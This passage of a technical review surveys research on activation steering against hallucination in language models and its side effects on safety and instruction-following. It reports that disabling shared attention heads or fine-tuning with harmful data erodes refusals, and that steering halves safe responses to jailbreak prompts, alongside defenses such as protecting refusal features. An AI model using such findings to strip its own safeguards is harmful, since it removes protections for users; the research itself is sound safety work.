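With edits down to −2, refusals weakened only a little, but accuracy rose by just 1.2 points. Larger gains came with a severe loss of safety. Overlapping directions could cause this sudden loss, because a model's preference for refusing can shrink steadily with no visible effect until it reaches zero on many prompts at once. The size of the edit could also cause it. Testing a random direction of the same length would have helped distinguish these two explanations.

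To locate the overlap, Mahmoud and colleagues switched off one head at a time. They scored each head by the resulting drop in the log-probability of a wrong answer minus the drop in that of the right answer, so a positive score means the head supports errors. They then repeated this with refusals in place of wrong answers and harmful responses in place of right ones. The heads that supported errors overlapped notably with those that supported refusals, and disabling the top 20 shared heads made the model much less safe.

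One weakness is that both rankings came from questions that the model had to answer with the letter A or B. Qian and colleagues found that the ranking of heads in a vision-language model depends strongly on question format, so some of the shared heads may just help the model pick a letter. Disabling 20 random heads would have been a useful comparison here too.

A single component for going along with the user can't explain why these edits had opposite effects on compliance. In *H-Neurons*, silencing the selected neurons generally made models less likely to comply with forbidden requests, whereas edits for truthfulness made Llama-3-8B-Instruct more likely to comply with them. Separate features that happen to share heads could explain both results, since an edit might then make refusal more or less likely. This is only indirect evidence about instruction-following, because Mahmoud and colleagues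 did not test word limits, formats or relevance to the request.

### Protecting refusal features

Their remedy applies to fine-tuning. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one on attention outputs. They used about 200 harmful prompts with refusals to find features that matter for refusing, and 500 commonsense questions with wrong answers to find features that matter for hallucination. They discarded any feature on both lists, and let the remaining refusal features span a subspace. At each training step they then removed the part of the gradient g (the direction in which training would change the weights) that lies in this subspace:

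g′ = g − Πg

where Π is the projection onto the refusal subspace. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on commonsense questions, either alone or with 10% harmful examples mixed in. As a control, they protected 100 random features per layer.

| Training data | Features protected | Correct on commonsense questions | Unsafe on AdvBench | Unsafe on StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
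| None | – | 45.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Clean | None | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Clean | Random | 81.9% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Clean | Refusal | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 10% harmful | None | 80.6% | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| 10% harmful | Random | 82.6% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| 10% harmful | Refusal | 82.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

Fine-tuning on clean data did little damage even without protection, and on roughly 500 AdvBench prompts the difference between 2.9% and 0.6% is about a dozen responses. The runs with harmful examples are more convincing. In those, protecting random features helped somewhat, but protecting the refusal features kept most of the model's safety. With clean data, protection lowered average accuracy on seven tests slightly, from 76.4% to 75.1%.

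The protection may be incomplete because the optimizer, AdamW, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately. If the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), the projected gradient might be (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to it. AdamW's first step would turn this into roughly (1, −1), which has a component of −0.2 along the refusal direction. Projecting after the rescaling would avoid this.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not combine the remedy with ITI or TruthX, so it is unknown whether protecting refusal features would let those edits keep their gains in truthfulness. The same method could in principle protect instruction-following features, if researchers could find them.

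### Directions that every answer uses

Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DecodeShare*, looked for directions that a model uses on every task while generating text. They ran models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a range of tasks and recorded one layer's activations at each newly generated token. After subtracting each task's average, they pooled the activations and found the main directions of variation. They counted a direction as shared if it accounted for at least 0.1% of the variation in every task. They then projected the shared directions out of the activations during generation, but not while the model processed the prompt.

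In one comparison, they removed 48 directions at layer 10. The last column, the accuracy expected from guessing, follows from the number of options in each test:

| Test | No edit | Shared directions removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 53.3% | 23.1% | 20% |
| StrategyQA | 49.6% | 52.8% | 50% |
| PIQA | 69.1% | 52.7% | 50% |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 26.5% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2% | 27.2% | 25% |
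| QASC | 48.9% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| LogiQA | 32.1% | 23.2% | 25% |

Accuracy fell by 19.5 points on average and ended up near chance on every test. Only StrategyQA didn't get worse, but accuracy there was already near chance. Removing 48 random directions changed the average by 0.3 points. Removing 48 directions estimated from the end of the prompt changed it by 0.2, so the directions that matter during writing are hard to find from the prompt alone.

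The shared directions were also unusually close to the output vectors for newlines, digits and words that introduce an answer, but not to those for sentiment words. Changing these directions could plausibly break a requested layout as well as lower accuracy.

It is less clear what the removal destroys. When Shao and colleagues put the removed component back at every step, they recovered every answer that the edit had changed, but this was guaranteed because it restores the original activation. They learned more from substituting the component from a different question, which worked about as well, so the component can't mainly carry the answer to a particular question. It may be closer to a constant that later layers depend on, and deleting it would put the model in a state it never normally reaches.

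This would fit a more general explanation in *Why Steering Works* (2026), which assumes that a model's activations normally stay near a limited region of activation space and that its abilities decline as steering pushes them out of that region. If so, any large enough edit can harm instruction-following, whatever concept its direction represents. Huang adds that the effect of removing an entire subspace may not predict the effect of a small move within it, so a typical edit against hallucination might do far less damage than these removals.

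Ordinary steering vectors overlap with the shared directions. For vectors that favour "yes" over "no", "true" over "false" or "good" over "bad", about 0.4 of the length lay in the shared subspace, compared with about 0.09 expected for a random vector and 32 directions out of 4,096. Removing the overlap made the good/bad vector slightly more reliable across differently worded prompts but weakened the yes/no vector, so it is not a general fix. Shao and colleagues did not try it on an edit against hallucination.

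They also found that it is better to judge a vector while the model writes than while it processes the prompt. Across 260 vectors in four groups, rankings from tests during writing had correlations of 0.59 to 0.77 with later usefulness, compared with −0.37 to 0.17 for rankings from prompt processing. This difference may matter for methods such as ITI, which estimates its vectors by running finished answers through the model but applies them as the model writes new ones.

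### Side effects as large as the intended effect

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, measured how removing the subspace for one behaviour affects others. Their main experiments cover five kinds of request that a model might refuse, such as requests for copyrighted material or help with scams. Each request appears in two prompts, one telling the model to comply and one telling it to follow safety policies strictly. The two main directions of the differences in activation form the subspace for that kind of request. They then projected the subspace out and measured the change in log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY):

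| Model | Same kind of request | Other kinds, average | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The average side effect was 91% to 96% as large as the intended effect. But all five kinds of request involve the same choice between refusing and complying, and the subspaces that Sharma and colleagues removed still contained the directions for that choice. Large side effects are therefore much less surprising here than they would be between truthfulness and obeying a word limit. The comparison with random subspaces is also a weak test, because two random directions out of 4,096 hold about 0.05% of an activation's squared length on average, so removing them hardly changes anything. Shao and colleagues ran a fairer control, using subspaces that removed as much of the activation as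 the shared one did.

In a test on Gemma-2-9B, using one direction per subspace produced an intended effect of 2.1 and an average side effect of 1.2. Using two directions raised these to 4.3 and 3.8. Adding a third raised the average side effect to 5.1 but left the intended effect almost unchanged at 4.2.

The overlap between two subspaces only weakly predicted the size of the side effects. After Sharma and colleagues removed the directions for the refusal decision, the correlation between overlap and side effect was 0.43 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 0.21 for Mistral-7B and 0.16 for Gemma-2-9B. Side effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests greatly changed decisions about sexual content, but the reverse edit had little effect. Sharma and colleagues suggest that removing a subspace has larger side effects if it lies close to the directions for the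 final decision. Results from the smaller models mostly support this, but in some of the larger models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, subspaces further from those directions had larger effects.

### Can similar directions predict side effects?

If overlapping directions were the main cause of side effects, the angle between two steering vectors should predict them. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, using 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another model scored every response for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect on a behaviour is the slope of its score against the steering strength.

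Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. General damage is an unlikely cause, because the strengths were low enough for the text to stay fluent, and random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points. One pattern, running from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation. An edit meant to change something else may therefore often also change an answer's length and detail, which matters when a user has set a word limit.

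The cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. The cosine is the same whichever of two behaviours is steered, but the side effects often differ. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This suggests that an edit that reduces hallucination by making a model hedge could also make it less thorough.

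Steering towards one behaviour can raise the score for a second, while steering towards the second lowers the score for the first, because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that detects it. Suppose that adding v_A = (1, 0) produces behaviour A, adding v_B = (0.6, 0.8) produces behaviour B, and probes with weights r_A = (1, −1) and r_B = (1, 1) detect A and B. The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Steering towards A changes the score for B by v_A·r_B = 1, but steering towards B changes the score for A by v_B·r_A = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

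Ong and colleagues base their forecasts on this distinction. From 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary responses per model, they train a probe r_j for each behaviour j at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that layer from the activation at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast effect of steering vector v_i on behaviour j is

(W v_i)·r_j

so the method carries the steering vector forward through the model and checks what each probe would read. It needs no steered text, and it covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

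These forecasts ranked side effects better than cosines did, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 compared with 0.14 to 0.28. Both are far below the 0.79 to 0.91 that measurement noise would allow. For the 10% of effects forecast to be largest, the forecasts were right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But cosines were right in 66% to 75% of cases on their own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods isn't statistically significant.

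The forecasts are worse at finding the behaviours that will change most. When Ong and colleagues flagged five behaviours for each steering vector, 25–34% of them were among the largest side effects. Flagging the behaviours most sensitive to steering in general raised this to 42–54%, but measuring that sensitivity took about 128,000 steered responses per model.

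## How much instruction-following is lost in tests?

Few studies have measured the effect on instruction-following directly, but their results are encouraging. Zhao and colleagues damped whatever departs from the context, and Lou and colleagues steered models between relying on memory and relying on a passage. Both methods raised IFEval accuracy, by roughly 1 to 8 points.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) and *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) are broader studies of side effects that target hallucination itself, but neither uses IFEval. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) measure relevance and answer quality more directly, but they don't steer against hallucination. The first makes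 models mention arbitrary concepts, and the second makes them more honest or compassionate. Huang warns that a change in sentiment or style is no evidence of better facts. The same caution applies to side effects, because a model that drifts off topic when steered to mention an unrelated concept may not do so when steered to be accurate.

### Hallucination edits: faithful to the wrong passage

Goyal and Daumé use "specificity" to mean how well an edit leaves everything except its target unchanged. Using questions from NQ-Swap, they edited four instruction-tuned models to answer from a supplied passage when it contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, Arkansas won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, but the altered passage names Duke, so the edited model should answer "Duke" when asked who won.

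They then tested what else had changed. They asked the same questions with no passage, and again with a passage on the same topic that doesn't contain the answer, such as one saying that Kentucky won in 1996. A model that is doing what the user asked should ignore that passage and answer "Arkansas". The results for a mean-difference vector were as follows:

| Model | Altered passage: passage's answer | No passage: right answer | Irrelevant passage: right answer | MMLU |
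|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% | 55% → 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% | 62% → 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% | 49% → 44% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% | 29% → 24% |

The edit worked, and the models could still answer from memory, but they became much worse at ignoring an irrelevant passage. Four other ways of building the edit had the same effect on every model, with losses of 10 to 25 points.

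The training examples suggest why. The examples to imitate paired an altered passage with the passage's answer, and the examples to avoid paired the same passage with the original answer. Goyal and Daumé also added questions without a passage to protect the model's memory. None of these examples required the model to check whether the passage answered the question, so a direction that means "if there is a passage, answer from it" fits them all.

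A model that names the 1996 winner when the user asked about 1994 fails to do what the user asked. But the test counts only exact matches with the right answer, so a model that replied that the passage doesn't cover 1994 would also lose the point, although many users would find that reply acceptable.

MMLU detected almost none of this. It also did not reveal a possible problem with the writing of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. One trained edit, ReFT-r1, left the model's MMLU score almost unchanged (62% to 63%), but perplexity on its responses to ordinary instructions rose from about 3.8 to 14.8. A perplexity of 14.8 means the text was about as unpredictable as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens at each step.

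Edits that were equally effective on the target also differed in how much they damaged other abilities. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ReFT-r1 and a vector trained directly to make the desired answers more likely both raised agreement with the altered passage by 22 points. MMLU accuracy was 53% with ReFT-r1 and 28% with the directly trained vector, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Some of these tests could not have detected a loss. Gemma-2-2B-it scored 0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both before and after editing. Goyal and Daumé attribute this mainly to poor instruction-following, since the model often found the right answer but didn't put it in the required format. More lenient grading showed similar performance with and without steering, which suggests that steering did little harm to the model's maths. But the test cannot show whether an edit made the formatting worse,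 because the model was already failing at it.

They found a similar pattern when they steered a different behaviour, needless refusal. Steering with a mean-difference vector lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of safe responses to plainly harmful requests only from 97% to 93%. When the requests included jailbreak text, steering lowered the rate from 55% to 27%.

### Hallucination edits: side effects on other tests

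Siu and colleagues applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Some edits targeted errors about a supplied context, which could contradict the model's memory, contradict itself or omit the answer. Others targeted errors on factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. The researchers then tested the edited models on datasets for reasoning, bias, refusal, sycophancy, morality and other behaviours.

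They summarize each edit with two numbers. If y is a score without the edit and y′ is the score with it,

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) ÷ (1 − y), over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²), over the other datasets

Effectiveness is the share of the remaining errors that the edit removed. Entanglement is the typical size of a side effect. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling, so if one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, the plain average is −1 but the entanglement is 7.1. Siu and colleagues also split the squares into harmful and beneficial changes. For edits against hallucination, the results in percentage points were:

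| Behaviour affected | Entanglement | Harmful part | Beneficial part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 6.9 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Social behaviour, such as sycophancy | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Misconceptions and faithful rewording | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Bias | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Refusal | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Most of these side effects were small, but the benefits were often small too. On Gemma-2-2B, four of the five methods made hallucination worse on average across the two kinds of error. On the Wikipedia questions, the best setting for each model scored only 11.5% to 14.5% in validation.

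The side effects also depended heavily on how the researchers built the vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, one vector aimed at factual errors reduced errors about a supplied context, while another increased them. Side effects differed between models too, and edits meant to reduce context errors moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. An average over methods and models is therefore a poor predictor of what any particular edit will do.

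These tests reveal little about long or carefully formatted answers. The models wrote a single token on multiple-choice questions and at most 64 tokens elsewhere, so the tests didn't check whether they could keep to a word limit or end with a required phrase. Siu and colleagues asked 180 questions about long documents, and hallucination edits changed accuracy on these by between −3.3 and +6.1 points. The largest change was 11 answers, and these questions were also multiple-choice.

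The closest thing to a measure of instruction-following is a count of invalid answers, where the model chose none of the options. These made up less than 4% of answers on seven of the eight multiple-choice datasets. On the eighth, where models choose between political statements, they made up 66.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 35.1% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B. But the counts combine edits against hallucination, bias and refusal. There is also no count for the unedited models, and Llama might decline to take sides in politics even without an edit.

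Because of these invalid answers, Siu and colleagues scored the political questions by comparing the probabilities of the options instead of reading the model's output. This is a sensible way to measure a leaning, but it records a choice even when the model would have refused to make one. Multiple-choice scores based on probabilities generally have this weakness, so an edit could stop a model from answering with a single letter, as instructed, without changing its score.

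### Steering towards other concepts

Yang and colleagues built a test suite, SteerScope, to compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. For each of up to 500 concepts, they tried to make the model mention the concept in answers to ordinary requests. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three of the suite's 15 measures: how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was.

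The next table shows how much relevance answers lose in English and, on average, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each change is relative to the unsteered model in the same language. The trained edit, A-PSR, acts at every layer and varies its strength from token to token.

| Model and method | Concept score gained (English) | Relevance lost (English) | Relevance lost (other languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
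| 2B, instruction in the prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 2B, mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 2B, trained edit | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 9B, instruction in the prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 9B, mean-difference vector | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 9B, trained edit | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

On the 2B model, the mean-difference vector reduced relevance more than twice as much as the prompt did and had about a third of the effect. The concept was usually just as strong in other languages as in English, but relevance fell further for 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough on the 2B model to compare, so an English-only test would have missed much of the loss.

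The problem did not show up in the fluency scores either. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 lowered relevance by 0.91 points, almost half the scale, but fluency by only 0.22. Many of its answers must have been readable but off-topic.

These results show that a mean-difference vector, the kind that ITI uses, can pull answers off topic while leaving them fairly fluent. But the figures are not estimates for hallucination edits, because the prompt tells the model to include the concept even if it doesn't help answer the question, and the training examples follow the same rule. An edit towards accuracy has no built-in reason to change the subject.

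The relevance score also misses some failures. The judge is instructed to consider only whether the answer is on the right topic, so if a user asks for a question to be translated and the model answers it instead, the response might still get full marks. In an earlier study with five human raters, scores from the same judge and prompts had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, about the same as the correlation among the raters themselves (0.57).

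Yang and colleagues combine 11 side effects into one composite loss by expressing each loss as a share of its scale and averaging them. At its chosen strength, the trained edit had a composite loss of 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model. By this measure, no activation method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. This result held for more than 99.8% of random weightings of the 11 measures. When nearly all the weight fell on a few measures, it still held for 89% of weightings on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model.

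IFEval is one of the 11 measures. SteerScope used 20 prompts for each of 50 concepts and measured strict accuracy per prompt, but it presents the results only as curves, not as a table of scores. The composite score can't show how much instruction-following was lost, because a 22-point drop in IFEval accuracy would add just 0.02 to it (0.22 ÷ 11), and small gains on a few other measures could cancel that.

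Herbster and colleagues worked with larger models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B, and a target closer to factual accuracy. They told each model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and steered it towards admitting the mistake. They measured side effects with MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's, so a win rate below 50% means steering made the answers worse.

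On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, adding a fixed vector lowered all three scores at the selected strength, and the scores collapsed at higher strengths. That strength was chosen to keep coherence (a score for fluency, structure and grammar) at 90% or more of its normal level, so keeping the text coherent was not enough to keep the answers good. In long conversations, the fixed vector also made the model repeat itself more than two methods that edit only some tokens did. A single-question test would not show this repetition.

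### Why one strength can hide a loss

A pass-or-fail test registers a change only when the model's decision flips. Suppose three prompts ask for an exact closing phrase, and the model's score for obeying exceeds its score for ignoring the instruction by 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. In this invented example, each unit of steering strength lowers all three margins by 1:

| Strength | Margins | Prompts passed |
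|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 3 of 3 |
| 1 | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 1 of 3 |

A test at strength 1 shows no loss, although the edit has removed two thirds of the smallest margin. A fourth prompt with a starting margin of 0.8, perhaps because it was longer or in another language, would already fail at that strength. This could be one reason why damage that hardly shows on standard tests appears with irrelevant passages, jailbreak text or requests in Korean. Recording the margins or testing several strengths would reveal the decline earlier.

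The rule for choosing an edit's strength can also make its side effects look smaller than they would be at a more effective strength. In their standard experiments, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. With this filter, one method aimed at context errors scored 49.3% in validation on Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, the same method at the same layer used three times the strength and scored 65.5%. Across their hallucination and refusal edits, removing the filter often more than doubled entanglement.

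A combined score can hide the exchange completely. SteerScope selects each method's strength with the harmonic mean of the concept, relevance and fluency scores:

overall = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Here C is the concept score, I is relevance to the instruction and F is fluency. An answer with C = 1, I = 2 and F = 2 gets an overall score of 3 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If a stronger edit doubles the concept score and halves relevance, the answer has C = 2, I = 1 and F = 2, and the overall score is still 1.5. The overall score can therefore hide a loss of relevance, and TruthfulQA's joint score has the same weakness.

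Many evaluations nevertheless report results at only one steering strength. FaithSteer-BENCH, a 2026 benchmark of how reliable steering would be in deployment, tests control, preserved capabilities and robustness to changed conditions, but Yang and colleagues note that it does so at only one calibrated setting per method. Goyal and Daumé also report results at one strength for each method and model, and Li and colleagues report the rise in web-text cross-entropy under ITI at one strength.

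SteerScope instead plots side effects against the concept score over a range of strengths. Methods can then be compared at equal benefit, which is fairer than comparing each at the setting that suits it best. A hallucination study could do the same by finding the strength at which each edit removes, say, 20% of false answers, and comparing IFEval accuracy at those strengths. Some low-strength edits in SteerScope improved scores unrelated to their target, and on MMLU the gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. Extrapolating from a single weak setting could therefore predict a gain where stronger steering causes a loss.

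### Counting repairs and newly broken answers

The net change in accuracy doesn't show how many answers the edit changed. Suppose a model follows 800 of 1,000 instructions, and an edit fixes 80 of the failures but breaks 80 of the successes. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the model now fails 80 instructions it used to follow.

If a is the accuracy before editing, r is the share of failures that the edit repairs and h is the share of successes that it breaks, then

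change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

In the example, the edit repairs 40% of failures (r) and breaks 10% of successes (h), and the two effects cancel. The harm rate h matters more when the original model is more accurate. At 80% accuracy, the edit raises accuracy only if h is less than a quarter of r. At 95%, h must be less than a nineteenth of r, so an edit that repairs 40% of failures can break only about 2% of successes before the gain is lost.

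Roy and colleagues' edit had a repair rate of zero, and Lou and colleagues' steering towards memory had a harm rate of 2% to 19% on questions without a conflicting passage. Neither result is about instruction-following, but anyone with the individual IFEval results before and after an edit could calculate both the repair rate and the harm rate.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues calculated the harmful and beneficial parts from whole datasets rather than individual answers. Across their edits against hallucination, bias and refusal, 515 dataset scores got worse, 343 got better and 132 didn't change. An unchanged score might mean that the edit had no effect, or that it repaired and broke equal numbers of answers.

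The two counts also help in judging whether the net result could be due to chance. Suppose an edit breaks 35 of IFEval's 541 prompts and repairs 20, a net loss of 15 prompts, or 2.8 points. If each changed prompt was equally likely to get better or worse, the net result would typically vary by about √(35 + 20), or 7 prompts, so a loss of 15 is hard to attribute to chance. If the edit instead breaks 115 prompts and repairs 100, the net loss is the same, but the typical variation is √215, or about 15 prompts. There is then little evidence of an overall decline, though the edit has changed the outcome of 215 prompts.

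Most SteerScope tests sampled the model's answers at random, so some outcomes would change even without an edit. Running the unedited model twice would measure how many. If 5% of the first run's successes fail on the second run, and 8% fail after an edit, the edit accounts for only about 3 of those 8 percentage points.

Tests should also score truthfulness and instruction-following on the same answers. Suppose an edit corrects the facts in 10 of 100 answers and breaks the requested format in 10. If these are the same 10 answers, the edit has produced no new answer that is both true and in the right format. If they are different answers, and the corrected ones already had the right format, the edit has made 10 more answers fully correct and spoiled up to 10 that were fully correct before. Separate averages for TruthfulQA and IFEval don't show which case occurred, because the two tests use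 different prompts.

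## How can an edit be made to spare instruction-following?

Researchers limit an edit's side effects in four main ways. They remove the part of the edit that would change a quantity they want to protect, restrict the edit to some of the weights or part of the activation, apply it only at some tokens, or train the change into the model. They rarely check instruction-following afterwards. Several of the methods below also steer towards a style or an instruction instead of away from hallucination.

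### Protecting a readout

Suppose a model's tendency to keep to a requested format depends on a linear readout, the single number r·h, where h is the activation and r = (1, 0). With h = (2, 1) and the hallucination direction v = (0.6, 0.8), as before, subtracting 1.25v moves h by (−0.75, −1) and lowers the readout from 2 to 1.25. Dropping the first coordinate of the move, the only one that affects the readout, changes the move to (0, −1). The activation becomes (2, 0), so the readout stays at 2 while the component along v falls from 2.0 to 1.2.

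This protection requires a larger edit. Removing the component along v completely now takes a move of length 2.5, compared with 2 for unconstrained projection, because each unit of length lowers the component by 0.8 instead of 1. If c is the cosine between v and r, the reduction per unit of length is √(1 − c²), which is 0.8 here because c = 0.6 and falls to 0.44 at c = 0.9. If v and r are parallel, no edit can change one component without changing the other.

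To protect several readouts at once, researchers can stack them as the rows of a matrix A and require Aδ = 0, where δ is the change to the activation. The vectors that satisfy this condition form the null space of A. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of A, and δ₀ is the original edit, the constrained edit is

δ = (I − QQᵀ)δ₀

Nobody has a list of the readouts that instruction-following depends on, so researchers use the model's activity on ordinary tasks to estimate which directions to protect.

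Huang warns that even a perfectly protected readout doesn't guarantee the same answer. One reason is that the output also depends on other tokens' scores. Suppose r·h is the score of a closing bracket that the user's format requires, and a rival token's score is (0.5, −1.5)·h. The rival's score starts at −0.5, below the bracket's 2. Editing h to (2, 0) raises the rival's score to 1.0. Removing the component along v completely changes h to (2, −1.5) and raises the rival's score to 3.25, so the model writes the rival token even though the bracket's score is still 2.

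The rescaling step before each layer is another reason. If it divides the activation by its length, the edit raises the readout that the next layer receives from 2 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.89 to 2 ÷ 2 = 1.

### Key-orthogonal projection

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) applies a geometric constraint to attention. An attention head scores each earlier token by the dot product of a query vector from the current token and a key vector from the earlier one. The method adds a steering vector s to the query, which changes the score of token j by s·kⱼ, ignoring a scaling factor. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so the edit raises token a's weight relative to token b's when s·(k_a − k_b) is positive.

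A strict null-space constraint is useless here. A query affects the output only through attention, and adding s to the query doesn't change attention if s is orthogonal to every difference between keys. An approximate version removes from s only the main directions in which the keys vary. Removing directions that held just 20% of the variance already eliminated most of the steering effect on TruthfulQA. The directions that damage other abilities are therefore largely the same ones that produce the steering effect.

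SKOP, their solution, protects less. On ordinary tasks, a typical head gives 80% of its attention to fewer than 30 "focus" tokens in a context of about 250. SKOP collects the differences between the focus tokens' keys and the other tokens' keys, finds the main directions of these differences, and removes those directions from the steering vector s. Suppose the focus tokens' keys differ from the rest by (2, 0) and from each other by (0, 1). Steering with s = (−0.6, 0.8) cuts the focus tokens' lead in attention score by 1.2 and shifts scores among them by 0.8. SKOP reduces s to (0, 0.8), which keeps the shift without changing the lead. It makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where s would disturb the lead most, and steers the others as usual.

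The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. IFBench, like IFEval, uses a program to check whether responses meet constraints. CAST steers only when the input meets a condition. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weights.

| Method | Joint TruthfulQA score | IFBench | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| ITI, all heads | 66.8 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
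| Plain query steering | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| CAST | 58.2 | 18.2 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 16.8 | 38.5 | 29.0 |

Plain query steering reduced the model's IFBench accuracy by more than half. SKOP reduced it by about a twentieth, with almost the same gain on TruthfulQA. This is good evidence that much of the damage is avoidable, but the last three columns average over four kinds of steering, which target truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility. Steering for truthfulness alone could do more or less damage.

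The unprotected methods probably also look worse here than in normal use. Luo and colleagues chose each strength only for its effect on the target, and they applied ITI to every head instead of the usual 48. They fitted SKOP to prompts that included instruction-following tasks, though fitting it to any single domain gave a similar trade-off. The main comparison has no prompting baseline.

The errors fit their explanation that steering draws attention away from important tokens. Under plain query steering, the model often overlooked quantities in maths problems, and once replied that a pizza's price was missing when the problem stated it. In another test, they steered the model to put its whole response in quotation marks while it looked up a value in a long text. At 16,000 tokens, it found the value 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with plain query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. It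 used quotation marks in 36.4% of responses with plain query steering and 71.6% with SKOP.

SKOP relies on query changes affecting only attention weights. Most edits meant to reduce hallucination instead change head outputs or the residual stream. Adding a vector to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and feed-forward activity at once, and Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

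### Separate subspaces for style and truth

In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem of protecting truthfulness from an edit that changes style. They steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat to write like Shakespeare or like *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. Ordinary steering vectors made many of its answers false.

The method uses probes to find which attention heads distinguish the style and which distinguish truth. In heads that distinguish both, it takes the K main directions of the style differences as the columns of V. It then multiplies the truth differences by I − VVᵀ to remove those style directions, and takes the main directions of what remains as the truth subspace. Finally, it adds a style vector and a truth vector, which are orthogonal and so can't cancel each other within the head.

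This procedure removes the directions that the two edits share from the truth edit and leaves the style edit intact. An edit against hallucination could use the same steps with instruction-following in place of style. The truth edit would then lose the directions it shares with instruction-following, which could make it less effective.

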